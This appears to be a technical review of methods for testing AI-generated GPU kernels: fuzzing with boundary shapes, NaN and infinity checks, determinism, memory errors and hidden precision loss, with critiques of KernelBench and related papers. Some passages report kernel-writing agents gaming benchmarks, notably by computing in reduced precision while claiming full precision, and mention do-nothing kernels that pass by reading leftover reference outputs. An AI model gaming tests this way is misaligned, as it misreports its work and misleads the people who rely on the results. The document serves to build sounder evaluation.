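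2. It picks a size for each dimension from a list, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025 for the width of a row, and a data type, fp32 or fp16. All choices follow from one master seed, so the same seed always produces the same cases.
3. It fills the tensors with values, by default spread evenly between −10 and 10.
4. A separate program on the CPU computes the answer in fp64 and rounds it to the data type under test.
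5. It compares the kernel's output with that answer, using an absolute tolerance for each operation and data type. Any NaN in the output also counts as a failure.
6. If a case fails, it looks for a smaller one that still fails. It reduced one softmax failure to a tensor of 1 × 1 × 3 elements.
7. It stores the exact inputs, so a developer can replay the failure later.

Memory layout could be another choice in step 2. A transposed tensor can hold its elements in a different order in memory from an ordinary tensor of the same shape, and a kernel that ignores this reads the wrong elements. Sarkar's fuzzer varies the layout, but the software that passes the tensors to the kernel puts them back into the standard order, so the published results provide no evidence about layout bugs.

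### A softmax that fails at width 3

One of Sarkar's test kernels computes a softmax in Triton, where block sizes are powers of two. A row of 256 elements fills its block, but a row of 3 needs a block of 4, and the kernel must fill the unused fourth position. It should use minus infinity, because exp(−∞) is 0. The buggy kernel uses 0, which adds 1 to the sum, as in the generated kernel for the mean of exp(x).

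For the row (0, 0, 0), each exponential is 1, the sum is 3, and each output should be 1/3. The buggy kernel computes a sum of 4 and returns 1/4. The error is 0.083, while KernelBench's original rule permits 0.013, so the kernel fails. Subtracting the row's largest value first doesn't remove the error, because that scales every term by the same factor, including the unwanted one. At width 256 there is no unused position, and the kernel is correct.

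Width 3 does not always make the test fail, though. For the row (6, 1, 2), the exponentials add up to about 413.5, so the extra 1 lowers the largest output only from 0.9756 to 0.9732, an error small enough to pass. Width 1 can't reveal the error at all, because a block of one has no unused position.

A large boundary shape can also hide the bug. A row of 1,025 elements needs a block of 2,048, which leaves 1,023 unused positions. With inputs between 0 and 1, the correct sum is about 1,761 and the buggy one about 2,784, so every output is 37% too small. But the largest output is about 0.0015, so its error of about 0.0006 is far below the tolerance of 0.01. Small boundary shapes are therefore the most useful for testing a softmax. In Sarkar's tests, this kernel failed 6 of 10 cases with boundary shapes only, none of 10 with regular shapes only, and 13 of 30 with a mixture.

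### The planted bugs

*The Correctness Illusion* (June 2026) reports a fuzzer's results on 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with a planted bug. The bugs include a GELU without its factor of 0.5, two normalisations without their square root, a LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and a matrix multiplication that overwrites its accumulator instead of adding to it. In about 1,440 test cases, the fuzzer caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a buggy version of FlashAttention and repeated the test on five types of GPU. The verdicts were the same on each.

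Sarkar planted these bugs to imitate mistakes that language models are known to make, and also chose the shapes that the fuzzer draws from. The result shows that the fuzzer can find such bugs. Sarkar acknowledges that the result does not measure how common they are in generated kernels.

The paper also marks all nine buggy kernels as passing a standard check at one fixed shape. This is hard to believe for GELU. A common way to compute it is

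0.5 · x · (1 + erf(x/√2))

and without the 0.5 every output doubles. At x = 1, the kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. KernelBench's original rule permits an error of 0.018 there, and the tolerance that Sarkar lists for fp32 GELU in the same collection is 0.0001. To pass at 0.01, every input would have to lie within about 0.02 of zero or below about −2.7. A tolerance of 0.5, like the one in the faulty vLLM test, would let the bug through for inputs between 0 and 1, but no version of KernelBench was that loose.

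*The Correctness Illusion* does not state the inputs or the tolerance behind its "pass" column. It attributes the missed bugs to testing a single shape with a tolerance larger than the error. Two later results contradict this. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, reports that the buggy GELU kernel failed every run, including those at ordinary shapes. Li and colleagues tested the ten buggy kernels with five random inputs and both tolerances at 0.01, and this simple check caught all ten without failing a correct kernel. The claim that a standard check misses these bugs is therefore convincing only for the two softmax kernels, and only at widths that leave no unused positions.

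### Seven ways to choose inputs

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* compares seven strategies on the 26 kernels. Each strategy had eight runs per kernel, 80 on buggy kernels and 128 on correct ones. Recall is the share of the 80 buggy-kernel runs that failed.

| Strategy | What it changes | Recall | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial values | zeros, tiny and huge numbers, infinities, NaNs | 99% | 94% |
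| Injected values | 5% of elements become NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary shapes | widths of 1, 3 and 7 only | 78% | 0% |
| fp32 only | one data type | 74% | 0% |
| fp16 only | one data type | 74% | 2% |
| Default | mixed shapes, values from −10 to 10 | 71% | 0% |
| Regular shapes | widths of 128, 256 and 512 only | 64% | 0% |

The adversarial strategy's 99% recall is little evidence that it can tell incorrect kernels from correct ones. When an input contains a NaN, a correct kernel often has to return a NaN, as the reference does. Sarkar's checker counted any NaN in the output as a failure, so it rejected nearly every kernel, and rejecting all of them would give a recall of 100%. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting NaNs and infinities wherever the reference also has them, but their extreme values still made seven of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels fail.

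Sarkar recommends boundary shapes as the routine test. But recall is measured over individual runs, and a developer wants to know whether any run exposes the bug. The published figures imply that the boundary strategy and the default mixture each made all ten buggy kernels fail at least once in eight runs. Regular shapes did not expose the two softmax bugs in any run.

Boundary shapes were also worse than the default for some bugs. An attention kernel that did not divide its scores by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, failed four of eight runs with the default and two of eight with boundary shapes. When D is 1, the missing factor is also 1, so the kernel is correct. The FlashAttention bug appeared in one boundary run and three default runs. At one failure in eight runs, about a third of new eight-run sets would miss it. A mixture of small boundary shapes and ordinary ones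 seems better.

Real bugs can be harder to trigger than planted ones. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports 82 bugs in 23 kernel libraries, found by comparing kernels symbolically. One is in a kernel for hardshrink, an operation that sets small numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The kernel is wrong only when the input is exactly 0.5, the default threshold, where it returns 0.5 instead of 0. Random inputs would probably miss this bug, but a fuzzer that includes each operation's thresholds in its inputs would find it easily.

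Some bugs can go undetected even when the test input triggers them. Another kernel in the study processes 4,096 elements per block and writes all 4,096 results even if the output has only 64. The 64 values are correct, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A test with a boundary shape runs the faulty code, but checking only the output tensor doesn't reveal the error. Vu and Tan estimate that comparing outputs could expose only 47 of the 82 bugs, even if a tester had a suitable shape and could try every possible tensor value.

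### How large the inputs can be

Large values help find overflow, but they can also make correct kernels fail, as in the mixed-sign sum of 4,096 terms that Du and colleagues scaled by 300.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose one thread adds 4,096 terms in order, each a standard normal value multiplied by 300. The running total typically reaches 300 · √4,096, or 19,200. Neighbouring fp32 numbers of that size are 0.002 apart, so each addition can be off by up to 0.001. Most of these errors cancel, so the total error is around 0.02. KernelBench's original rule permits an error of about 192 for an output of 19,200. But about 40 outputs in a million lie between −1 and 1, because their positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For those, the rule permits an error of only 0.01 to 0.02, so a correct kernel can fail.

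A tester who wants large values can give them all the same sign. With inputs between 0 and 300, the sum is about 614,000 and the rule permits an error of about 6,100, while the rounding error is below 1. A tolerance based on the sum of the terms' absolute values would also allow much larger inputs.

Du and colleagues rebuilt the fuzzer from *The Correctness Illusion* with input magnitudes spanning a factor of a million, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They present this as a fault in the published method, but Sarkar gives the fuzzer's default range as −10 to 10, well below the limit, so the false rejections may come from the reconstruction. The rejections still show how easily a fuzzer can cross the limit if nobody runs a correct kernel on the same inputs.

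Extreme values can't replace ordinary ones. Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only dense random inputs exposed. If a tensor is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads from the wrong position usually reads another zero, which hides the fault.

### The 31% estimate

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2025, was an early attempt to measure the effect of weak inputs on KernelBench. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini three generated kernels for each level 1 task and asked it to look for flaws and write a test for each. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI's kernel-writing system. They concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

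The paper does not specify whether the 31% is in percentage points or relative to the true rate. If KernelBench had passed 80% of the kernels, the true rate would be 49% in the first case and about 61% in the second. The figure also comes from one system's kernels and depends on what counts as an error. The paper criticizes KernelBench for, among other things, not varying shapes and memory layouts, so the 31% may include kernels that are correct at the shape they were written for.

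The paper's one worked example, a layer normalisation kernel, is also doubtful. The kernel supposedly reads uninitialized memory if a block has more threads than the row has elements. But in the printed code, every thread first writes its partial sum to that memory, and a thread without elements writes zero. The kernel would read bad data only if the launch code reserved too little memory.

Later tests support the view that many of these kernels are wrong. Li and colleagues tested 227 AI CUDA Engineer kernels, one per task, that the system's records list as correct. With five ordinary random draws and a tolerance of 0.0001 for fp32, 95 failed. Some may have failed because the software setup had changed, but varied inputs are clearly not the only reason for the gap.

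### Should the shapes vary?

Zhang and colleagues defend their use of fixed shapes by arguing that hand-written kernels are fast mainly because they are built for known shapes. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop with a fixed bound of 64, the number of channels in the task. The fixed bound lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If the input had more than 64 channels, the kernel would skip the extra ones without a warning.

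*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) also assumes fixed input shapes, on the grounds that developers tune, and often recompile, machine-learning kernels for the shapes they expect. It still varies the values, using ten families of inputs that include sparse tensors, tied values and values that cancel when summed.

Du and colleagues object that testing with fixed shapes misses whole classes of faults. KernelBench's shapes mostly fill their blocks evenly, so the code for a partly filled block never runs. Fixed shapes can also hide indexing faults. If a kernel steps through matrix A using the width of matrix B, the mistake has no effect when both matrices are square, whatever values they contain.

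*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests every kernel on combinations of shape, data type, memory layout and parameters, and a kernel has to pass all of them. This suits its aim of finding kernels that can replace existing operations in PyTorch and other libraries. Kernels in production software differ in the range of inputs they are designed for. According to Vu and Tan, vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models, have separate RMSNorm kernels, one of which accepts any row width while the other is optimised for the widths its developers expect.

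Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "one shape" with "one convenient shape". A benchmark could fix a task at 1,025 × 771 instead of 1,024 × 1,024. The model could still specialise its kernel for that shape, but the test would run the code for partly filled blocks, and mixing up rows and columns would usually change the result. A library would still need tests at every kind of shape the kernel accepts.

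Tests on fp16 and bf16 inputs should count kernels that do not run separately from kernels that return wrong answers. Li and colleagues found 362 kernels that passed every fp32 test and failed only on fp16 or bf16 inputs. All but three failed because they did not run on those formats, and most had never been claimed to support them.

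## Properties that can be checked without a tolerance

Some properties of a kernel either hold or fail, so the tester does not have to decide how large an error to accept. Non-finite values (NaNs and infinities) should appear in the output where the reference has them. Repeated runs on the same input should return the same bytes, and a new call should not overwrite the result of an earlier one. No thread should access memory outside its buffers or race with another thread.

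In August 2026, Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha published an audit of 2,638 generated kernels that had already passed another system's checks. According to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, 39.5% had failures that would count as failures at any tolerance. Most of these failures involve NaNs and infinities, so the figure depends on how a kernel should handle them.

### NaNs and infinities

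A NaN is the result of an operation with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞. Almost everything computed from a NaN is also NaN, so an error that produces a NaN deep inside a network usually reaches the final output, where somebody notices it. A kernel can easily stop a NaN from spreading this way. For example, a ReLU kernel that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise will turn a NaN into 0, because NaN > 0 is false, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

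Ordinary random inputs contain no NaNs and can't reveal the difference. A test for it has four steps:

1. The tester puts NaNs and positive and negative infinities at known positions in an otherwise ordinary input.
2. The harness runs the reference and the kernel on that input.
3. The checker compares the positions of the NaNs in the two outputs, and the positions and signs of the infinities. Any mismatch is a failure.
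4. If the test also covers ordinary values, the checker compares the remaining elements with the usual tolerance.

The correct output for an infinite input depends on the operation. For a softmax of the row (1, −∞, 2), exp(−∞) is 0 and all three outputs are finite. Attention kernels use this to ignore some positions. For the row (1, ∞, 2), subtracting the largest value gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN, and the sum spreads the NaN to the whole row. Sarkar's rule of failing every NaN would reject a correct softmax on this second row.

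A kernel that loses a NaN can damage a training run. When Shah and Shrestha trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they traced a NaN near step 250 to a parameter that had drifted until the model's internal state grew without limit. If their kernel had replaced the NaN with an ordinary number, training would have continued on corrupted data. PyTorch's tool for fp16 training checks gradients for NaNs and infinities to decide whether to skip a step, so a kernel that removes them can defeat this safeguard.

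Hardware vendors' own software has the same fault. Veit cites tests by Wen and colleagues in which batch normalisation on an AMD GPU replaced NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data. On Apple hardware, an operation that only changes a tensor's shape turned NaNs into zeros.

### Repeated runs

To test for determinism, the harness runs the kernel several times on the same input and compares the output bytes. If they differ, the result depends on something besides the input, such as the order in which threads finish or the contents of uninitialized memory. A kernel with a random step, such as dropout, needs the same seed each time.

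Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that led the company to add this test. Wafer's agent had fused a matrix multiplication, dropout and softmax into one kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU, and the measured speedup was 104.89 times. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block, 256 more than the hardware has. The installed version of AMD's software did not reject the request, and the kernel returned garbage. Each softmax row had 16,384 outputs averaging 0.00006, so the garbage passed at a tolerance of 0.001.

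Wafer's staff became suspicious because the kernel took only 0.020 milliseconds. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 69 billion operations, which would mean a speed of about 20 times the GPU's fp32 peak. (Wafer puts the factor at about 1,000, which is a miscalculation.)

Wafer blames two small arrays that went past the memory limit. But the published code does the whole matrix multiplication before it uses those arrays, and an MI300X cannot do that in 0.020 milliseconds. The kernel probably never ran, and the harness compared leftover memory with the reference.

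Wafer now rejects any kernel whose outputs differ between runs. It also empties PyTorch's memory cache between timing runs, so that the same stale data is less likely to come back. But if a kernel writes nothing, the stale data could still be identical every time. Filling free memory with NaNs before each run is more reliable, because any element the kernel fails to write then shows up as NaN. PyTorch has a setting that does this for newly allocated tensors.

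Wafer makes the comparison with PyTorch's torch.equal, which compares values. A NaN never equals another NaN, so a correct kernel that returns one would fail on every run. Comparing the raw bytes avoids this.

Detecting a rare race condition takes many runs. Shah and Shrestha use five repeats, and one of Veit's contracts requires 100. If a race changes the output in one run out of 1,000, five runs have a 0.5% chance of exposing it and 100 have a 10% chance. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

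### When results may differ between runs

A correct kernel can return slightly different numbers on each run if its threads add to a shared total in no fixed order. Such kernels usually rely on atomic addition, an instruction that lets many threads add to the same memory location without losing any additions. PyTorch's index_add operation behaves this way. Veit cites measurements by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which the results of index_add on an H100 varied by up to about 0.000005.

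Adding numbers in a fixed order can slow a kernel down. Veit cites Qiang and colleagues, who found that making the FlashAttention-3 backward pass deterministic reduced its throughput by up to 37.9%. Many users would reasonably accept differences in the last digits to avoid that slowdown.

Veit wants every kernel with atomic operations to declare one of three levels: identical bytes, agreement within a relative difference of 10⁻⁷, or no guarantee. The middle level is almost useless for fp32 because neighbouring fp32 numbers differ by a relative 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a one-step difference can exceed the limit.

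The size of the variation between runs helps to distinguish harmless rounding from a race, because a race that loses whole terms of a sum usually changes the result far more than reordering does. However, judging by size requires a tolerance. Atomic additions of integers and atomic maxima of ordinary numbers can be checked without one, because their results do not depend on the order of operations and any variation points to a bug.

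### Storage shared between calls

A kernel can reserve memory for its output once and write every later result into the same place. A program may need two results at once, for example when it applies the same layer to two images, and both would then contain the second result. To detect this, the tester calls the kernel on one input, keeps the result, calls it on a second input, and checks whether the first result has changed or the two outputs overlap in memory. KernelBench doesn't detect this fault because it compares each output before it makes the next call.

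Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel that reused its output buffer and had a recorded speedup of 4.04. They attribute the speedup to this reuse, which seems unlikely unless the matrices were small, because PyTorch already recycles freed memory with little overhead. Reusing a buffer is acceptable if the caller knows about it, as with functions that take the output tensor as an argument.

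A kernel's output can also occupy memory that still holds the reference's answer, as probably happened in the result that METR discarded. A kernel that does nothing can then pass, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common exploits of KernelBench. Filling free memory with NaNs just before the kernel runs also prevents this.

### Memory errors and races

Comparing outputs often misses a stray memory access, so testers also use tools that monitor memory accesses directly. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, for example, can report reads and writes outside an allocation, reads of uninitialized memory, and threads that use the same shared memory without a barrier between them. It slows kernels considerably, so small input shapes are best for these tests.

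PyTorch can hide out-of-bounds accesses from this test. It takes large blocks of memory from the GPU and divides them among many tensors, so an access past the end of one tensor may land in another and look valid. The tester has to switch this behaviour off.

A test can also place each tensor in the middle of a larger buffer and fill the margins with known values. If the margin values have changed after the run, the kernel wrote out of bounds. This would catch the kernel that Vu and Tan found, which writes 4,096 results for an output of 64 elements. Filling the margins with NaNs can also reveal out-of-bounds reads, because a NaN usually spreads into the output.

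The same memory error can be harmless on one GPU and serious on another. In *Why CUDA kernels silently corrupt memory and how to catch the bug*, West describes a kernel that wrote one element past a shared-memory buffer. On the developer's graphics card the write hit unused padding, but on the cluster it overwrote live data and training produced wrong numbers. Indexing operations can also behave differently across hardware. Veit reports that Wen and colleagues counted about 1,700 cases in which NVIDIA and Intel hardware raised an error for an out-of-bounds index and an AMD GPU returned a plausible value.

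Barriers don't prevent every race. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, discusses kernels that stay on the GPU and load one tile of data after another. The hardware loads each tile asynchronously while the threads do other work. Even if every thread waits at a barrier after reading a tile, the next load can overwrite the tile too early unless the kernel also contains a fence, an instruction that orders ordinary and asynchronous memory accesses. Removing the fence from a similar example caused visible races even though the barrier remained. Symbolic methods can find some races without running the kernel.

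### Kernel Contracts

All these tests assume that someone has decided how the kernel should behave. Veit's *Kernel Contracts*, from April 2026, proposes recording these decisions in a fixed eight-part form. The table paraphrases the contract for non-finite values.

| Part | Contract C-EXC-01 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-EXC-01 |
| Scope | all kernels that accept floating-point inputs |
| Precondition | at least one input element is NaN or infinite |
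| Postcondition | the output follows the kernel's declared policy: pass the value on, mask it, or raise an error |
| Tolerance | none; the output must match the policy exactly |
| Reference | the rules for NaN and infinity in IEEE 754, the floating-point standard |
| Measurement | put NaNs and infinities at various positions and observe the output |
| Violation | the kernel replaces a NaN with another value and has not declared that it does so |

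This contract requires the kernel's developer to choose and state a policy on NaNs, which need not be to pass them on. Veit gives 12 classes of contract, covering precision, ordering, compiler effects and exceptional values. Each must come with at least one kernel that satisfies it and one that violates it but passes basic tests, because both are needed to check whether the measurement can distinguish them.

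### The twelve-gate verifier

Shah and Shrestha turned this approach into a verifier with 12 tests, which they call gates. Before using it on other people's kernels, they tried it on 19 deliberately broken kernels, including some that return their input unchanged, store an old answer or work for only one shape. The verifier rejected all 19 and accepted the correct reference.

Ten of the twelve gates apply to the kernels in the audit. The other two, which check gradients and hardware limits, need information that the dataset does not contain. Each failure rate below covers only the kernels to which that gate applied.

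| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities match the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps an fp32 accumulator for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Reordered sums stay within the derived rounding bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct in fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
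| Treats subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct on inputs built to expose a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical bytes in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

None of the 12 gates checks for out-of-bounds accesses, although Veit has a contract for out-of-bounds indices. The audit detects a memory error only if the error crashes the kernel or changes a result.

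### How 8,920 examples became 2,638 kernels

The kernels come from drkernel-coldstart-8k, a public dataset for teaching language models to write Triton kernels. Each example ends with a kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. A model trained on this data also learns to repeat any mistakes in it.

| Filter | Kernels left |
|---|---|
| All examples | 8,920 |
| The reference uses matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, a scan, normalisation, convolution or a reduction | 3,134 |
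| The dataset records a positive speedup | 2,970 |
| The reference takes a floating-point tensor as input | 2,919 |
| The kernel did not fail because of the compiler or the sandbox | 2,638 |

The first filter removes almost two thirds of the examples, including all the purely elementwise ones, so the results don't describe the whole dataset. The second filter relies on recorded speedups because the dataset doesn't record whether kernels are correct. A recorded speedup shows that the original system timed the kernel, and Shah and Shrestha infer from this that the kernel had passed that system's checks. But the system recorded a speedup of 36 for at least one example whose output their harness could not read.

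They also ran their own reimplementation of KernelBench's original check on the same kernels, with five trials and both tolerances at 0.01. It accepted 93.7% of them. The reimplementation gave the same result as KernelBench's code on 98.5% of the 1,030 kernels they tried with both.

| | Passed the verifier | Failed the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Passed KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Failed KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

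In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one gate. With KernelBench's later fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, the number that passed the benchmark's check but failed the verifier dropped only to 1,263, so a tighter tolerance does little to reduce the disagreement between the two.

A stricter check rejects everything a looser one rejects and more, so all the disagreement between them should go one way. Shah and Shrestha get this backwards when they argue that a merely stricter check would disagree with KernelBench in both directions, and that the split of 1,487 to 14 therefore points to a real blind spot. The split shows that the verifier is stricter than KernelBench, but not whether its requirements are reasonable.

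### Does the verifier reject correct kernels?

As a positive control, Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own kernels through the same gates, and all seven passed. They had used six of the seven to set the verifier's tolerances, so only the seventh is an independent test of them. The gate for other shapes applied to only one kernel.

The control found a missing input check in one kernel. The fix added the check to both the kernel and the reference, which changed that gate's verdict from "failed" to "not applicable". The verifier's own developers wrote all seven kernels in the control, so the kernels are likely to share the verifier's assumptions. Widely used kernels written by other people would have made a more convincing control.

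The two researchers also examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had accepted and the verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright and eight to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance. The other seven were out of scope. One of the 31, an RMSNorm, returned a NaN for inputs around a million, although fp32 can easily square and sum values of that size.

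The sample was chosen to cover every type of failure, so the 23% share (7 of 31) does not carry over directly to all 1,487 remaining disputed kernels. But the sample was drawn before the last filters were applied, and those removed only 46 of the 1,533 disputed kernels, or 3%, so some of the remaining rejections are probably out of scope as well.

### What the 39.5% consists of

The 39.5% is 1,043 kernels with at least one of five faults:

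- 868 did not reproduce the reference's NaNs and infinities.
- 126 returned different bytes on repeated runs.
- 62 failed to run, for reasons the compiler and sandbox filter did not cover.
- 25 reused their output storage.
- 16 caused a CUDA error.

Without the non-finite test, the figure falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%. This equals the sum of the last four groups, so no kernel belongs to two of them. Atomic additions could explain some of the 126 nondeterministic kernels, and excluding all 126 leaves 103 kernels, or 3.9%. Shah and Shrestha concede that some of the 62 kernels that failed to run appear to have failed because of the software setup. Excluding all 62 as well leaves 41 kernels, or 1.6%.

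The kernels not counted in these lower figures may still be incorrect. Even without the non-finite test, 42.9% of the kernels failed at least one gate. Most of those failures involve a tolerance, another number format or a new shape, so they can be disputed in ways that the 39.5% figure was meant to avoid.

Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, even if its developers never promised to handle NaNs. KernelBench-style tasks require a faster module and test it on ordinary numbers. But if the original module passes a NaN on and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the swap changes the program's behaviour, whether or not someone prefers the new behaviour.

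For a kernel that goes into training code, the reply is convincing, because people and software both use NaNs to detect failures. It is weaker for an optimisation that relies on finite inputs. For example, a kernel that multiplies by a triangular matrix can skip the half that is all zeros. This saves about half the work and is correct for all finite inputs. But 0 · ∞ is NaN, so a reference that does the full multiplication may return NaN where the kernel returns a number. Under Veit's contract, such a kernel could pass if its developer documented the difference.

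A benchmark could report non-finite failures separately, so that users who know their inputs are finite can ignore them. It could also give no verdict when the task does not specify the behaviour. *KernelAudit* (2026), a method for auditing kernel checkers, explicitly abstains when it cannot resolve a check.

The results may also be specific to this dataset. Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 CUDA kernels from the archive of Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. All of them failed at first, mainly because they support only fp32. Without the precision tests, 43 (20.2%) failed. Of these, 37 failed at other shapes, nine mishandled subnormals, four were nondeterministic and one returned wrong values on varied inputs. Some kernels failed more than one test.

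None of the 43 kernels failed the non-finite test, whereas failures of that test account for most of the 39.5% in the first dataset. The researchers took the first suitable kernels in the archive instead of a random sample, and the archive contains many attempts at each task. The 213 kernels may therefore cover only a few operations, perhaps ones in which a kernel is unlikely to drop a NaN. In the first dataset, the share of kernels with one of the five faults ranged from 26.2% for softmax to 59.1% for reductions, excluding attention, which had only eight kernels.

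## Reduced precision passed off as full precision

A kernel can keep every NaN in place and return the same bytes on every run, yet still compute in lower precision than the task requires. Lower precision is faster partly because fp16 and bf16 numbers take half the memory of fp32 numbers, so intermediate results take about half as long to write and read back. Tensor Cores also multiply low-precision numbers much faster than CUDA cores multiply fp32 numbers. Zhang and colleagues put bf16 at twice the speed of TF32.

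*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) found that passing off reduced precision as full precision was the most common way for kernel-writing agents to game its benchmark. The agents submitted 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions) that computed in a lower precision, such as fp16, and converted the result back. The benchmark permits lower precision if the output meets a tight tolerance, so the errors in these kernels were presumably too large. However, a language model that read the source code rejected some of them, and it may have done so based on the code alone.

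### Where a kernel loses precision

Precision can drop at five points:

- The kernel rounds its inputs to fp16 or bf16 before multiplying them. *KernelOPT* (2026), which uses agents to search for faster kernels, reports a speedup of 2.89 for one such matrix multiplication. The kernel also had new launch settings, so the share of the gain that came from rounding is unknown.
- The Tensor Cores round the inputs themselves, in TF32 mode. Triton does this by default for fp32 matrix products on NVIDIA GPUs that support it, so a model can write such a kernel without intending to.
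- The kernel keeps a running total in fp16 or bf16 instead of fp32.
- The kernel computes in fp32 but stores a result in a smaller format and reads it back.
- The kernel calls fast, approximate versions of functions such as exp.

Rounding an input to fp16 or TF32 changes it by up to 0.05%, and rounding to bf16 changes it by up to 0.4%. Fast functions introduce much less error. Shi's limit on the relative error of Triton's fast exp grows with the size of the argument, and is 0.00014% for exp(−10).

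These faults also occur in code that people maintain. Shi reproduced two from the history of Liger-Kernel. A LayerNorm kernel saved each row's mean and inverse standard deviation in the input's format, and a loss kernel kept the result of a matrix multiplication in that format. The library's own tests missed both. Sometimes the platform is responsible. Veit cites a finding that software for Huawei's Ascend chips casts data to a lower precision in some conversions without raising an error.

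### A sum that stops halfway

Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones in order and keeps the total in fp16. The format has ten stored significand bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers from there to 4,096. When the total reaches 2,048, the next addition should give 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The hardware rounds such ties to the number whose last significand bit is zero, which is 2,048. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the kernel returns 2,048, half the correct answer. With a bf16 accumulator, the total stops at 256.

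A different order of addition hides the fault. If 256 threads each add 16 ones and then combine their totals in pairs, fp16 can hold every partial sum exactly, so the kernel returns 4,096.

### Why random inputs miss it

The next table assumes that one thread adds random numbers between 0 and 1 with an fp16 accumulator. The typical error in the first four rows is a standard deviation, calculated by treating each rounding as random. The last column applies KernelBench's original rule, with both constants set to 0.01.

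| Terms | Correct sum | Typical error | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 14 | 20 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 41 |

Up to a few hundred terms, the fault is practically undetectable. At 1,024 terms, about three outputs in 1,000 exceed the limit, so a large output tensor will probably fail and a small one may pass. Above 2,048 terms, every new term is again too small to change the total. If 256 threads share the work, the error stays well within the limit at all these lengths.

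A kernel that rounds its inputs can pass a much tighter tolerance. For example, a kernel might round its inputs to the nearest fp16 or TF32 number before computing a matrix product with 4,096 terms per output. With inputs between 0 and 1, each output is about 1,024. The rounding errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.006. KernelBench's later fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 permits an error of 0.10, so the kernel passes. With normally distributed inputs, the typical error is about 0.017, but the outputs are only around 64 in size, so the same tolerance permits 0.0065 and the kernel fails.

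The inputs therefore need mixed signs. The hidden tests of Zhang and colleagues multiply all inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. Every product in a plain matrix multiplication stays positive, so these tests would not expose this rounding either. Weak inputs and loose tolerances help explain why KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of the precision faults that Du and colleagues planted.

### Probes for internal precision

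A tester can choose inputs for which full and reduced precision give clearly different answers. *Rigel* (2026), a study of the matrix hardware in Apple's M4 Max GPU, starts with 448 and adds 0.0625 to it 127 times. The exact sum is 455.9375. Near 448, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so an fp16 accumulator drops every small term and stays at 448, an error of 1.74%.

The small terms have to be roughly between 1/4,000 and 1/16,000,000 of the large term, so that fp16 drops them and fp32 keeps them. Shi tried products below the lower limit on an A100, and the GPU dropped them even though it accumulates in fp32, so a probe with terms that small would fail correct kernels.

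Splitting the sum among threads weakens this probe too, because the small terms can add up before they are combined with the large one. Using two large numbers that cancel avoids this problem. Suppose the input is 32,768, then 4,094 ones, then −32,768. An fp32 accumulator returns exactly 4,094 in any order, since every partial sum is a whole number that fp32 can hold. An fp16 accumulator that adds from the left returns 0. If 256 threads take 16 consecutive numbers each and combine their totals in pairs, the fp16 result is 4,064. That is 0.7% too low and would pass at a tolerance of 0.01, so the tester has to require the exact answer. For a matrix multiplication, these numbers can fill a row of the first matrix, with ones everywhere in the second.

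The probe suggested in Veit's contract for accumulators uses inputs that approach overflow in the lower format. The largest fp16 number is 65,504, so 4,096 terms of 32 overflow an fp16 accumulator in any order. The probe works only if the output is fp32, and it can't detect a bf16 accumulator, which has nearly the same range as fp32. The contract also requires the result to be within one ULP of the exact sum. This is too strict for long sums, where ordinary fp32 rounding errors often add up to several ULPs.

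A different test for rounded inputs is to multiply a matrix by the identity matrix, which should return the original matrix unchanged. If every entry of the original is 1 + 2^-12, or about 1.00024, a kernel that rounds its inputs to the nearest fp16 or TF32 number returns a matrix whose entries are all exactly 1. An entry of 100,000 distinguishes the two formats, because it overflows in fp16 but not in TF32.

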